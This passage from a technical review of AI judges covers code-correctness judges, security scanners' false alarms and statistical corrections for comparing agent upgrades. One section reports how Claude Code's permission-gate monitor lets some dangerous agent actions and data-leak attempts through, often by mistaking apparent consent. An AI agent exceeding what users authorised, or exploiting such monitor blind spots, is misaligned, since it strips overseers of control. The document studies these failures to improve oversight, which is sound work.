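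| Customer-service conversations | GPT-5 mini | 19% | GPT-6 Sol | 79% |

On the patches, GPT-6 Sol was still the better judge overall, because it accepted much less wrong work. In Jin and Chen's tests, stronger judges did not always reject less correct work either. On MBPP with the verdict-only prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs, compared with 35.9% for GPT-4o, an older model. Very weak judges seem prone to false rejection, but a stronger judge can still reject much correct work if its threshold or standard is strict.

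There is much less evidence on whether the author's strength matters. Jin and Chen used the benchmarks' reference solutions, so they could not test whether judges treat correct work from weak and strong models differently. The judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* underestimated the correctness of programs written by people, and judges may also underestimate reference solutions.

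Zhou and colleagues directly varied which model produced the work, and Li compared 35 coding agents. In both studies, judges accepted correct work somewhat more often when it came from stronger models. The customer-service agents are an exception, since GPT-6 Sol rejected more of the stronger agent's successes, but we can't infer a general effect of capability from two agents that also differ in their habits. So far, there is little evidence that widening the capability gap by improving only the agent raises the judge's false-rejection rate.

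Even if a judge's error rates stay the same, false rejections can make up a larger share of its rejections as the agent improves, because more of the agent's work is correct. Suppose a judge has GPT-4o's verdict-only error rates on MBPP, rejecting 35.9% of correct programs and 96.3% of wrong ones. If half of an agent's programs are correct, 27% of the judge's rejections are mistaken. If 90% are correct, 77% are mistaken.

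## Security warnings triggered by surface patterns

A judge that reviews code for security can also reject correct work by warning of a nonexistent danger. Many of these false alarms are pattern-matched warnings, where the judge reacts to a familiar sign of danger without establishing that harm is possible. The judges in Jin and Chen's study mostly reported that a program did not work, whereas these warnings claim that someone could misuse it.

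Suppose a login page looks up the name that a visitor has typed. A programmer could write the lookup in either of these ways:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

User.query.filter_by(name=name).first()
```

The first line pastes the visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` changes the condition to "the name is x, or 1 equals 1". That is true for every user, so the database returns all of them. Security researchers call this attack SQL injection.

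The second line uses SQLAlchemy, a database library that parameterises the query. It sends the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database looks for a user literally named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

Both lines pass untrusted text to the database. A judge that warns about both has recognised that pattern but has not checked whether the text can change the command. Checking this requires knowing how the library works. If the project wraps the lookup in its own function, the judge must also find and read that function.

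### Safe code among real vulnerabilities

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 security scanners on 796 hand-labelled places in 26 Python web applications. Of these, 676 were vulnerabilities and 120 were traps, meaning code that looks suspicious but is safe. The paper gives the SQLAlchemy lookup as an example of a trap. Ten of the scanners were general language models that could search the code and run commands.

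The table shows five of the scanners. The last column is an estimate from the other two.

| Scanner | Vulnerabilities found | Warnings that were correct | Approximate false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% | 92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.2% | 74.8% | 80 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 26.3% | 92.7% | 14 |
| Kolega.Dev (specialised, uses a language model) | 80.9% | 38.8% | 863 |
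| Semgrep (fixed rules) | 17.5% | 20.5% | 459 |

These figures do not show how often each scanner flagged a trap, because a warning about any unlabelled code also counts as a false alarm. Still, Grok flagged at most about 14 of the 120 traps, but it also missed nearly three quarters of the vulnerabilities, so it may rarely issue warnings at all. At least 740 of Kolega.Dev's false alarms were about code outside the 120 traps.

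The scoring may also hide some mistakes, because a scanner gets credit for finding a vulnerability even when its warning could equally match a nearby trap. Pellew and Raza develop one of the scanners, Kolega.Dev. It ranks first on their preferred score, which gives finding vulnerabilities nine times the weight of avoiding false alarms, but sixth when the two count equally.

The applications are teaching examples with about one vulnerability per 30 lines. Ordinary code has far fewer, so a much larger share of a scanner's warnings would be false at the same error rates.

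### What caused 5,896 false alarms

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 scanners on 24 open-source projects or parts of them, including sections of the Linux kernel. The scanners were five specialised tools built on language models, two general coding agents and four traditional analysers. Of the 6,442 warnings they examined, 5,896 (92%) were false.

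The two general agents issued few warnings but differed widely in accuracy. Of the 44 warnings from OpenAI's Codex, 9 were false, compared with 103 of the 131 from Claude Code. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, so Codex may have checked potential problems more thoroughly.

However, Codex also labelled all the warnings as true or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of these labels by hand and agreed with 94.4%. Their sample of up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project included every warning Codex had reported, so bias towards its own warnings probably does not explain the difference.

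Two of the researchers drew up a list of causes from 355 warnings, and Codex then assigned one main cause to each false alarm. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for each tool.

| Main cause | All tools (5,896) | Tools with a language model (4,008) | Traditional analysers (1,888) | Claude Code alone (103) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code treated as security-relevant | 63% | 75% | 38% | 42% |
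| Missing context from other functions or files | 15% | 8% | 28% | 19% |
| Overlooked check, clean-up or other safeguard | 9% | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| Impossible path through the program | 7% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 6% | 3% | 13% | 6% |

The most common cause is also the closest to simple pattern matching. In one example, a language model mistook a variable named `new` for newly allocated memory, because `new` is the C++ keyword for allocating memory. It then warned that the program might use memory it had failed to allocate.

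Missing context produces a different kind of mistake. Claude Code warned that a function in the Linux kernel could return early without releasing some memory. The calling function releases the memory whenever this happens, but Claude Code had not traced the code to that function.

The order of the checks inflates the count in the top row. Codex first checked whether the tool had picked out code relevant to security, and looked for other causes only if it had. If it had not, the warning went into the first category even when it had other faults. One tool, IRIS with GPT-4, supplied 1,640 of the 3,734 cases in that row. Without it, the category's share among tools with a language model drops from 75% to 64%.

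Li and colleagues also replaced the original model in each specialised tool with GPT-5.4 to test whether a stronger model would help. The share of IRIS's warnings that were false fell from 97.8% to 78.7%, and the number of warnings fell from 2,789 to 268. IRIS uses its model partly to decide which functions in a project handle untrusted data, so a better model could prevent many false alarms by identifying those functions more accurately. The other four tools did not clearly improve. KNighter, which has a model write checking rules for a traditional analyser to apply, went from 48 warnings to 270, and the share that were false rose from 81% to 96%.

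### Do judges memorise the signs of danger?

If a judge reacts to surface patterns, changing how a program is written should change its verdict even when the program does the same thing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, then tested them on 2,740 Java programs, 1,325 of which were safe.

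The models received source code in some tests and a syntax tree in others. A syntax tree is a nested outline of a program's structure, like the one a compiler builds. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Input at test | Safe programs flagged | Vulnerable programs flagged | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Source code | 76.3% | 83.0% | 0.07 |
| About 3,100 programs as source code | Source code | 86.6% | 94.8% | 0.08 |
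| About 70,700 programs as source code | Source code | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| None | Syntax tree | 99.9% | 100% | 0 |
| About 3,100 programs as source code | Syntax tree | 58.3% | 72.3% | 0.14 |

More training made the model flag more programs of every kind, until it flagged all of them. Giving the lightly trained model syntax trees removed 427 of its 1,147 false alarms and added 53 new ones. Neither the model nor the programs' behavior had changed, so the verdicts that changed depended on the form of the text.

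Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised names and phrases associated with vulnerabilities in C and C++, and that the syntax tree broke up these cues. The results by vulnerability type give this some support. False alarms fell most, by 53 percentage points, for weak random numbers, where safe and unsafe Java code may differ mainly in whether it names `SecureRandom` or `Random`. They fell by 10 points for command injection, where the structure of the call matters more.

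But the model also flagged fewer of the truly vulnerable programs, which means that much of the change came from it giving fewer warnings overall. False alarms about weak encryption rose by 10 points, which the explanation does not predict. Llama showed a weaker form of the same overall pattern, with false alarms falling from 98.3% to 90.5%. The experiment is good evidence that these models rely on surface form, but weaker evidence about which features they rely on. The models tested are also far smaller than those developers now use to review code.

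### Vulnerable functions and their patched versions

A security patch often changes only a line or two, so the repaired function looks almost the same as the vulnerable one. A judge that has learned what dangerous functions look like will probably flag both. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the "semantic trap" in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*

Researchers trained five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on real C and C++ functions. They trained each model twice, once to give only a verdict and once to also write out its reasoning. One training set paired each vulnerable function with an unrelated safe one. They then tested the models on new pairs of this kind and on vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions.

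| Trained to give | Unrelated safe functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Vulnerable functions flagged, patch test | Youden index, patch test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 22–30% | 94–95% | 97–98% | 0.02–0.03 |
| Reasoning and verdict | 21–30% | 40–65% | 46–69% | 0.03–0.06 |

The verdict-only models looked fairly good when tested on unrelated functions, with false alarms on less than a third of safe code, but they were close to useless on patched functions. Training with reasoning greatly reduced the false alarms but barely improved the models' ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code, because they also missed many more vulnerabilities.

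Training directly on patched functions did not solve the problem either. The verdict-only models' Youden index on new patches rose only to between 0.05 and 0.11. Wrong labels may account for part of this poor result, since Huang and colleagues cite only a label accuracy above 50% for their three source datasets.

The 94–95% figure may be too high. The verdict-only models flagged 80–85% of the vulnerable functions in the first test but 97–98% in the patch test, although both tests drew on the same pool of vulnerable functions. If the researchers split the two datasets into training and test sets separately, most of the vulnerable functions in the patch test would already have appeared in training. The models might then have flagged the patched versions because these closely resembled vulnerable functions they had memorised.

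Huang and colleagues found that the verdict-only models did better when the patch had changed more of the function, which would fit a judge that relies on the amount of visible change. But the correlations were tiny, between −0.03 and −0.07, and pairs that differ by only a few characters are harder for anyone to tell apart, even a human expert. The models that reasoned showed no clear correlation, but their poor performance on all the pairs might have hidden a real one.

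Another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, used the written reasoning to sort the errors by cause. For one of the models, misread control flow accounted for 32% of false alarms and 6% of missed vulnerabilities, while invented behaviour of library functions accounted for 18% and 5%. Warning about the SQLAlchemy lookup would be a mistake about library behaviour.

### False alarms about an agent's actions

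A judge that approves an agent's actions faces a similar problem. The text of a command that deletes files may not show whether it destroys someone's work or removes temporary files that the agent has just made.

The judge in Claude Code's permission gate is instructed to err on the side of blocking in its first pass, and it then reviews any action it flagged a second time, more slowly. When Anthropic tested the gate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the second pass lowered the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

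It also withdrew some correct warnings, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases of the agent going beyond what the user wanted, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even when the false-alarm rate is only 0.4%. If 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, that rate produces about 40 mistaken blocks, compared with at most 20 correct ones.

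| | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,980 | Dangerous actions blocked, of 20 | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 848 | 19 | 98% |
| Both passes | 40 | 17 | 70% |

The second pass avoids about 808 false alarms but lets through two more dangerous actions. This is worthwhile unless missing a dangerous action is at least roughly 400 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Missing a command that could wipe a production database may well be that bad, and a false alarm usually does little harm because the agent can try another approach.

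The number of dangerous actions in the example is invented, and the share of blocks that are false alarms depends heavily on it. That share would be about 96% if 2 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, and about 19% if 200 were.

Surface patterns can also make a judge accept an action it should block. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It found something that resembled consent and did not check whether that consent covered the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", which does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

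Anthropic has since given the judge more of the facts it needs to tell harmless actions from dangerous ones. For example, Anthropic reports that it tells the judge whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code there, and whether there are unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

### Comparing the judge with human reviewers

In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one planted dangerous command. The judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the judge allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

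Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this trial, so the trial compares only how many dangerous commands each caught. A judge that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The judge probably did not catch more just by blocking indiscriminately, because its false-alarm rate on employees' traffic was low, but that rate was measured on an earlier version of the judge and a different set of actions.

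The testers also knew they were working in a test environment, where a dangerous command could do little harm. They might have been more careful with their own files, though Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work.

The share of sessions that include a block does not by itself show that the judge is useful. Anthropic also cites this figure as evidence, reporting that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

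### Writing down where a rule stops

Some false alarms may come from vague instructions. A rule against "permanently deleting data" leaves the judge to decide whether it covers moving a file to the trash. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested whether stating what a rule covers would help.

The experiment used 2,643 artificial tool calls, labelled against 28 rules. Some calls were harmless but written to look dangerous, such as a dry run of a deletion or a note that quoted a delete command. The judges were mostly decision models, which return a probability for each rule. In one condition, each rule had only a one-sentence definition. In the other, it also had examples of what it did and did not cover.

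The results for one of the models, Jev 1.14, were:

| | Definition only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False alarms per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |

The interruption rate is much higher than the false-alarm rate for a single rule because the judge checks every action against 23 rules, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt an action. If errors on different rules were independent, a judge with a 2.49% false-alarm rate per rule would interrupt about 44% of harmless actions (1 − (1 − 0.0249)²³). The actual rate was lower, probably in part because errors tend to occur on the same actions. Adding rules to a gate will therefore likely cause more interruptions, even if each rule seems accurate.

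Unlike Anthropic's second pass, the longer rules reduced both missed violations and false alarms, so the models became better at telling violations from harmless actions, not just more or less willing to raise warnings. All 23 models still available for this comparison detected more violations, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. On 60 harmless actions from new scenarios, Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to 4.

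Beno then replaced the names of commands, tools and files in the examples with general descriptions. The ten strongest models' detection of violations changed by at most half a percentage point, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. The stronger models apparently applied the boundary itself, while the weaker ones relied partly on matching names. This is some of the most direct evidence that weak judges depend more on surface patterns, though it concerns missed violations rather than false alarms.

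The improvement may be smaller in real use. GPT-6 wrote the tool calls. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the labels and wrote the examples, using the same written rulebook for both. The examples therefore showed the judges how the labels had been decided, which a developer's own examples might do less well. Examples that GPT-6 wrote also helped, but less consistently. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes the product that uses these rules.

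The 4.8% is also not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Beno's test deliberately included harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic measured ordinary work, most of which probably looks harmless.

### Does a stronger author trigger more false alarms?

Few studies test whether false alarms become more common when the code's author is stronger than the reviewer. People wrote the applications in *RealVuln*, and the other code studies used test programs or open-source projects without varying the author's ability. Anthropic's figures combine all its employees' traffic.

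A stronger agent might trigger more false warnings if its code is safe for reasons a weak reviewer does not know, such as a guarantee from an unfamiliar library or a check in another file. It might trigger fewer if it puts safeguards where the reviewer can easily see them or avoids suspicious-looking code.

Li's method of comparing coding agents on the same issue could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would collect patches from weak and strong agents, have security experts confirm which were safe, and give the safe ones to a single judge. If the judge flagged the stronger agents' patches more often than the weaker agents' patches for the same issue, the issue's difficulty could not explain the difference.

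## Why a fixed judge can misjudge an upgrade

A judge's error rates depend on the work it reads, so they can change when an agent is upgraded even if the judge stays the same. Judges accept more failures from stronger agents, for example, so an upgrade can raise the false-acceptance rate. This can mislead developers, who often run the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks before a release, score both with the same judge, and assume that any difference in score comes from the agents.

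Some monitoring tools have the judge re-score a fixed set of labelled outputs from time to time. Li points out that this can reveal changes in the judge, but not new errors it makes on the new version's work, because the fixed set contains none of that work.

### What a judged difference measures

Let *p* be a version's true success rate, *A* the rate at which the judge accepts correct work, and *F* the rate at which it accepts incorrect work. As in the earlier patch example, the judged success rate is *F* + *J* × *p*, where *J* is the Youden index, *A* − *F*.

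If *A* and *F* are the same for both versions, *F* cancels when we subtract one judged rate from the other, leaving J × (p_new − p_old). A judge with a *J* of 0.27 would report a 10-point improvement as 2.7 points. Statisticians call this attenuation. As long as *J* is positive, the better version stays ahead, but its lead is harder to detect.

If the error rates differ between the versions, there is a second term:

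judged difference = J_old × (p_new − p_old) + δ

δ = (A_new − A_old) × p_new + (F_new − F_old) × (1 − p_new)

The term δ is the effect of differential error. It can be positive or negative, and it does not shrink when the two versions are equally good.

Suppose both versions succeed on 60% of tasks and the judge accepts 87% of the correct work from each. Suppose also that it accepts 60% of the old version's incorrect work and 70% of the new version's. The judged success rates are then 76.2% and 80.2%, a 4-point gain even though the true rate is the same. With these error rates, the new version's true success rate could be up to about 23 points lower than the old one's, and it would still score higher.

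A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key, like the one in Kim and colleagues' study, can completely reverse a ranking. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this happens on yes-or-no questions when every version correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong.

The judge's error rates can also change with the mix of tasks that each version solves or fails, so Li separates this effect from errors specific to the agent.

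### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Before collecting any verdicts on the coding agents, Li chose 20 pairs of successive releases from the 35 submissions described earlier. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed the scaffold, the reasoning effort or the model variant. Three judges assessed each pair, giving 60 comparisons.

Differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons. Li simulated a judge without differential error by shuffling each judge's verdicts among agents that had the same test result on the same issue. This simulated judge would show a detectable effect in only about 1% of comparisons. In the real data, the agent-specific part of the error averaged 6.4 points in size, and the task-mix part averaged 3.5 points.

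The judges and the tests led to different release decisions in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement but the tests did not. In the other three, only the tests showed a significant improvement. The judges and the tests never showed significant changes in opposite directions.

One of the pairs compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a later configuration that used more reasoning and a newer scaffold. The success rate on the tests changed by −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to 4.4. The gain was 8.0 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and 9.6 points when GPT-6 Sol was, and both intervals excluded zero.

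The judges were more confident in these eight upgrades than the evidence justified, though the upgrades may still be real. In six of them, the new version did better on the tests, but by too little to rule out chance.

Decisions differed in 18.3% of the real comparisons, compared with about 32.7% of those with the simulated judge. The simulated judge had no differential error, but attenuation still shrank the gains it measured, so it often missed real improvements. The real judges missed few, probably because their differential error mostly favoured the new version, which was usually better. On average, differential error added 6.8 points to the judged gain and attenuation removed about 4, so the judges overstated improvements by 2.8 points.

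Differential error therefore changed which mistakes the judges made in this set, without making wrong decisions more common. A developer using these judges will tend to announce progress too early, whereas a developer using a judge that only shrinks the measured difference between versions will tend to keep the old version too long. The outcome can be worse, as in the customer-service conversations, where GPT-6 Sol confidently preferred the weaker agent.

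### Close comparisons

A judge that ranks a wide range of agents well can still be unreliable at judging a single upgrade. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 configurations of 14 models on customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. The ranking by its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by the benchmark's own measure of success. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps.

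The 95% interval for that 31% runs from 11.6% to 50%. Some of the reversals may also come from errors in the measured success rates, which are uncertain when two agents are this close. Still, pairs this close are common in practice. They made up 55% of the pairs among the better half of the agents, and half of Li's upgrades changed the success rate by less than 5 points.

The amount of attenuation also depends on what the judge has to assess. Bodhwani and colleagues' main judge saw the whole transcript and had to consider whether the agent had resolved the task. They also had a model rate only how satisfied the customer would be, without seeing the task or the tool calls. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.49 for task success, which is no better than guessing.

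The researchers then deliberately weakened one agent, for example by limiting how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but the main judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.54 to 0.21, and the satisfaction ratings barely changed. When a score contains almost no information about success, any difference in scores between two versions must come from something else.

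### Correcting the score with known error rates

If a developer knows *F* and *J*, the true success rate follows from the judged one:

p = (judged success rate − F) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges. The developer estimates *F* and *J* from a calibration set, a sample of work with both the judge's verdicts and reference labels.

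*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why a judge's raw scores need correction. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong work and rejects 10% of right work, its raw score overstates every success rate below 75% and understates every rate above it. An agent below 75% and an agent above it therefore look closer than they are.

Dividing by *J* also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose the judge is calibrated on 100 right and 100 wrong runs of the old version in the example, where *J* is 0.27. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval for the corrected success rate would extend about 20 points either side, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labelling 200 randomly chosen runs and ignoring the judge would narrow that to about 7 points either side.

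The correction is attractive mainly because a developer might label one version's work as a calibration set and reuse it to correct the scores of every later version. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new agent succeeds more or less often than the agents in the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates on right and wrong work stay the same. But an upgrade can change those error rates.

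### Reusing the old version's error rates

Applying the old error rates to the new version removes attenuation but leaves the differential error, which the correction divides by the old Youden index. The error in the new version's estimated success rate is

δ / J_old

In the example, the corrected rate for the new version is (0.802 − 0.60) / 0.27, or about 75%, although its true rate is 60%. The correction increases the comparison's error from 4 points to about 15.

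Li found the same problem in real comparisons. The table shows the average size of the error in the difference between two agents. The uncorrected figures for customer service are approximations calculated from Li's ratios.

| Agents | Uncorrected | Corrected with another agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, 20 upgrades | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |
| Web agents | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
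| Customer service, airline | About 7 points | 28 points |
| Customer service, retail | About 11 points | 46 points |

For the coding agents, the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with the nearest possible value. The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any differential error by roughly three to five.

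Some of the increase in error is noise, which the correction also magnifies. Reusing the calibration multiplied the average error by a factor of 1.7 for the simulated judge and 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also varies by judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it had assessed, reusing the calibration raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

Bodhwani and colleagues also found that when they recalibrated their judge on some agents or customer types, the recalibration did not transfer to others.

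### Checking whether calibration can be shared

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison: whether *J* is large enough for the correction to be stable, and whether the difference in *J* between the two models (ΔJ) is close to zero.

Fiedler tried this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Differences are Gemma's success rate minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

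| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| *J* on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| *J* on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| ΔJ | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| True difference | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, one shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |

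In biology, both checks clearly indicated a problem. The uncorrected score ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled that model's apparent lead. Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

The mathematics result is more worrying because the checks looked acceptable. *J* was moderate for both models and the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were nearly equal. Fiedler therefore treats the checks as warnings, not as proof that calibration can be shared.

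The checks also undo much of the benefit of sharing calibration, which was meant to avoid labelling work from both models. A developer needs those labels to estimate ΔJ.

### How much a judge can add to labelled data

If the new version's work needs labels anyway, a judge might at least reduce how many. Dorner and colleagues found a limit on this saving. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdict and the reference label. With unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each label worth at most

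1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. If the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. A judge of this kind can therefore at best double the value of the labelled data, however many verdicts it gives.

High agreement does not guarantee any saving, because a judge that accepts every output agrees with most of a strong agent's labels but adds no information.

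Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlation for real judges, on multiple-choice questions and on pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers. In nearly every case, the judge less than doubled the value of a label, even when it was somewhat stronger than the evaluated model. The clear exception came when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped a little, and raised the value of a label to slightly above double for one moderately weaker model.

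The doubling limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge may then agree with the labels more often than the agent succeeds. Both results also assume that the developer labels a uniformly random sample of the work.

Doubling is also a best case. In the running example, the judge agrees with the reference labels on 68% of the old version's work. That is higher than the agent's success rate, so the theorem does not apply. But the judge's ρ² is only about 0.10, so 200 labels with this judge are worth about 221 without it.

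### Auditing both versions on the same tasks

Prediction-powered inference combines a few labels with many of the judge's verdicts, without assuming anything about the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average score on all the work and subtracts the judge's average error, estimated from a random labelled sample. Because the sample is random, the judge's mistakes in it are representative of its mistakes overall, whatever causes them.

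Li applies this to upgrades in what he calls a paired audit:

1. Run both versions, and the judge, on every task in the pool.
2. Draw some of the tasks at random.
3. Obtain the reference label for both versions' work on each of those tasks.
4. Calculate the difference between the versions with the formula below, and a confidence interval for it.

difference = λ × (judged difference on all tasks) + (true difference − λ × judged difference) on the audited tasks

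The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. The original method uses λ = 1. A refined version, PPI++, uses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. This λ is close to zero if the judge is uninformative.

Suppose the judge's scores rise by 4 points on the whole pool. On 80 audited tasks, they rise by 5 points, but the test scores rise by only 1.25. With λ = 1, the estimated gain is 4 + 1.25 − 5 = 0.25 points. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.8 + 1.25 − 1 = 1.05 points. With λ = 0, the judge's scores are not used, and the estimate is 1.25 points.

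Li simulated such audits on the 20 upgrades. With 80 audited tasks and no judge, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide on average and contained the true difference for the pool 94.3% of the time. Adding the judge with λ = 1 widened the interval to 19.8 points. With PPI++, the interval was 14.2 points wide, about 5% narrower than without the judge, with 94.1% coverage. Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained the true difference in 80% of comparisons.

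Coverage was lower in small audits, at 89.5% with 20 tasks, because λ cannot be chosen reliably from so few labels. Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks. The judges helped somewhat more on the web agents, where they narrowed the interval by 13% with 80 tasks.

The saving is small partly because two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only tasks with different outcomes show which version is better, so the judge has to recognise the difference on those. Across the upgrades, the median correlation between the judged and true differences on a task was 0.21, compared with 0.31 between the judge's verdict on a single run and that run's outcome.

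Li also estimated how many tasks an audit needs. Suppose the two versions' outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and one version succeeds 5 percentage points more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in a pool of 300 tasks, the developer would have to audit about 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a judge as informative as those for the web agents. If the developer wants to know which version will do better on future tasks, the numbers rise to 778 and 613, so a benchmark of a few hundred tasks is too small with or without a judge.

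The paired audit is therefore reliable mostly because of its labels. Li advises using the judge to decide which upgrades to audit, and basing the release decision on the audit. This advice matters most when labeling takes a lot of work, such as when an expert has to read each run. When a test suite can easily check every patch, there is little reason to audit only a sample.

Prediction-powered inference can still give a misleading result when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ favoured the right model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. The method is unbiased over repeated random samples, so the particular division into calibration and test questions may explain the error. In mathematics, its estimate was −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value.

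### Setting bounds on the judge's error rates

Ruling out implausible error rates is another way to get more from a small labelled sample. Shen and colleagues estimate the agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely. They restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the labelled sample.

For example, if a judge accepts 18 of 30 wrong runs, the method's default range for the judge's false-acceptance rate is roughly 50% to 69%. More labels narrow the range.

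These limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods on two tasks, classifying toxic comments and detecting unsafe answers. Setting separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Setting limits on the judge's error rate introduces some bias. If the limits exclude the true rate, the estimate stays wrong however much data the developer collects. Shen and colleagues calculate the limits from labels on the same model they are evaluating, which makes a large mistake less likely. A developer who took the limits from the previous version would reintroduce the problem of reused calibration. The method has not yet been tried on agents' runs.

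### Auditing when errors depend on the run

A judge's error rates can change after an upgrade even if the judge doesn't know which version of the agent it is reading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of the web-agent runs. In that analysis, three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. If an upgrade makes an agent's runs longer, such a judge will reject more of the agent's successes.

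Ameur and colleagues' protocol, published in November 2026, starts with a random pilot audit. The developer uses the audit's labels to check, for each kind of run, whether the judge is informative and whether the calibration data include both successes and failures. If there is no audit and some kinds of run fail this check, the protocol gives a range instead of a single success rate. In one simulated example, the range was 44.5% to 64.5% and the true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, below the range.

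If there is money for more labels, the developer runs a second round of labeling that concentrates on runs whose outcome is hardest to predict. To keep this from biasing the result, the developer records each run's probability of selection and weights the run's correction by the inverse of that probability. A selected run that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, and one that had a 50% chance counts twice.

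In a simulation with four agents, applying the same correction to all of them produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts. The correction already used the exact average error rates for the calibration runs, so more calibration labels would not have helped. The audited estimates had a bias of less than 0.3 points. Concentrating the labels on uncertain runs, rather than choosing runs uniformly, reduced the average error only from 2.3 points to 2.1.

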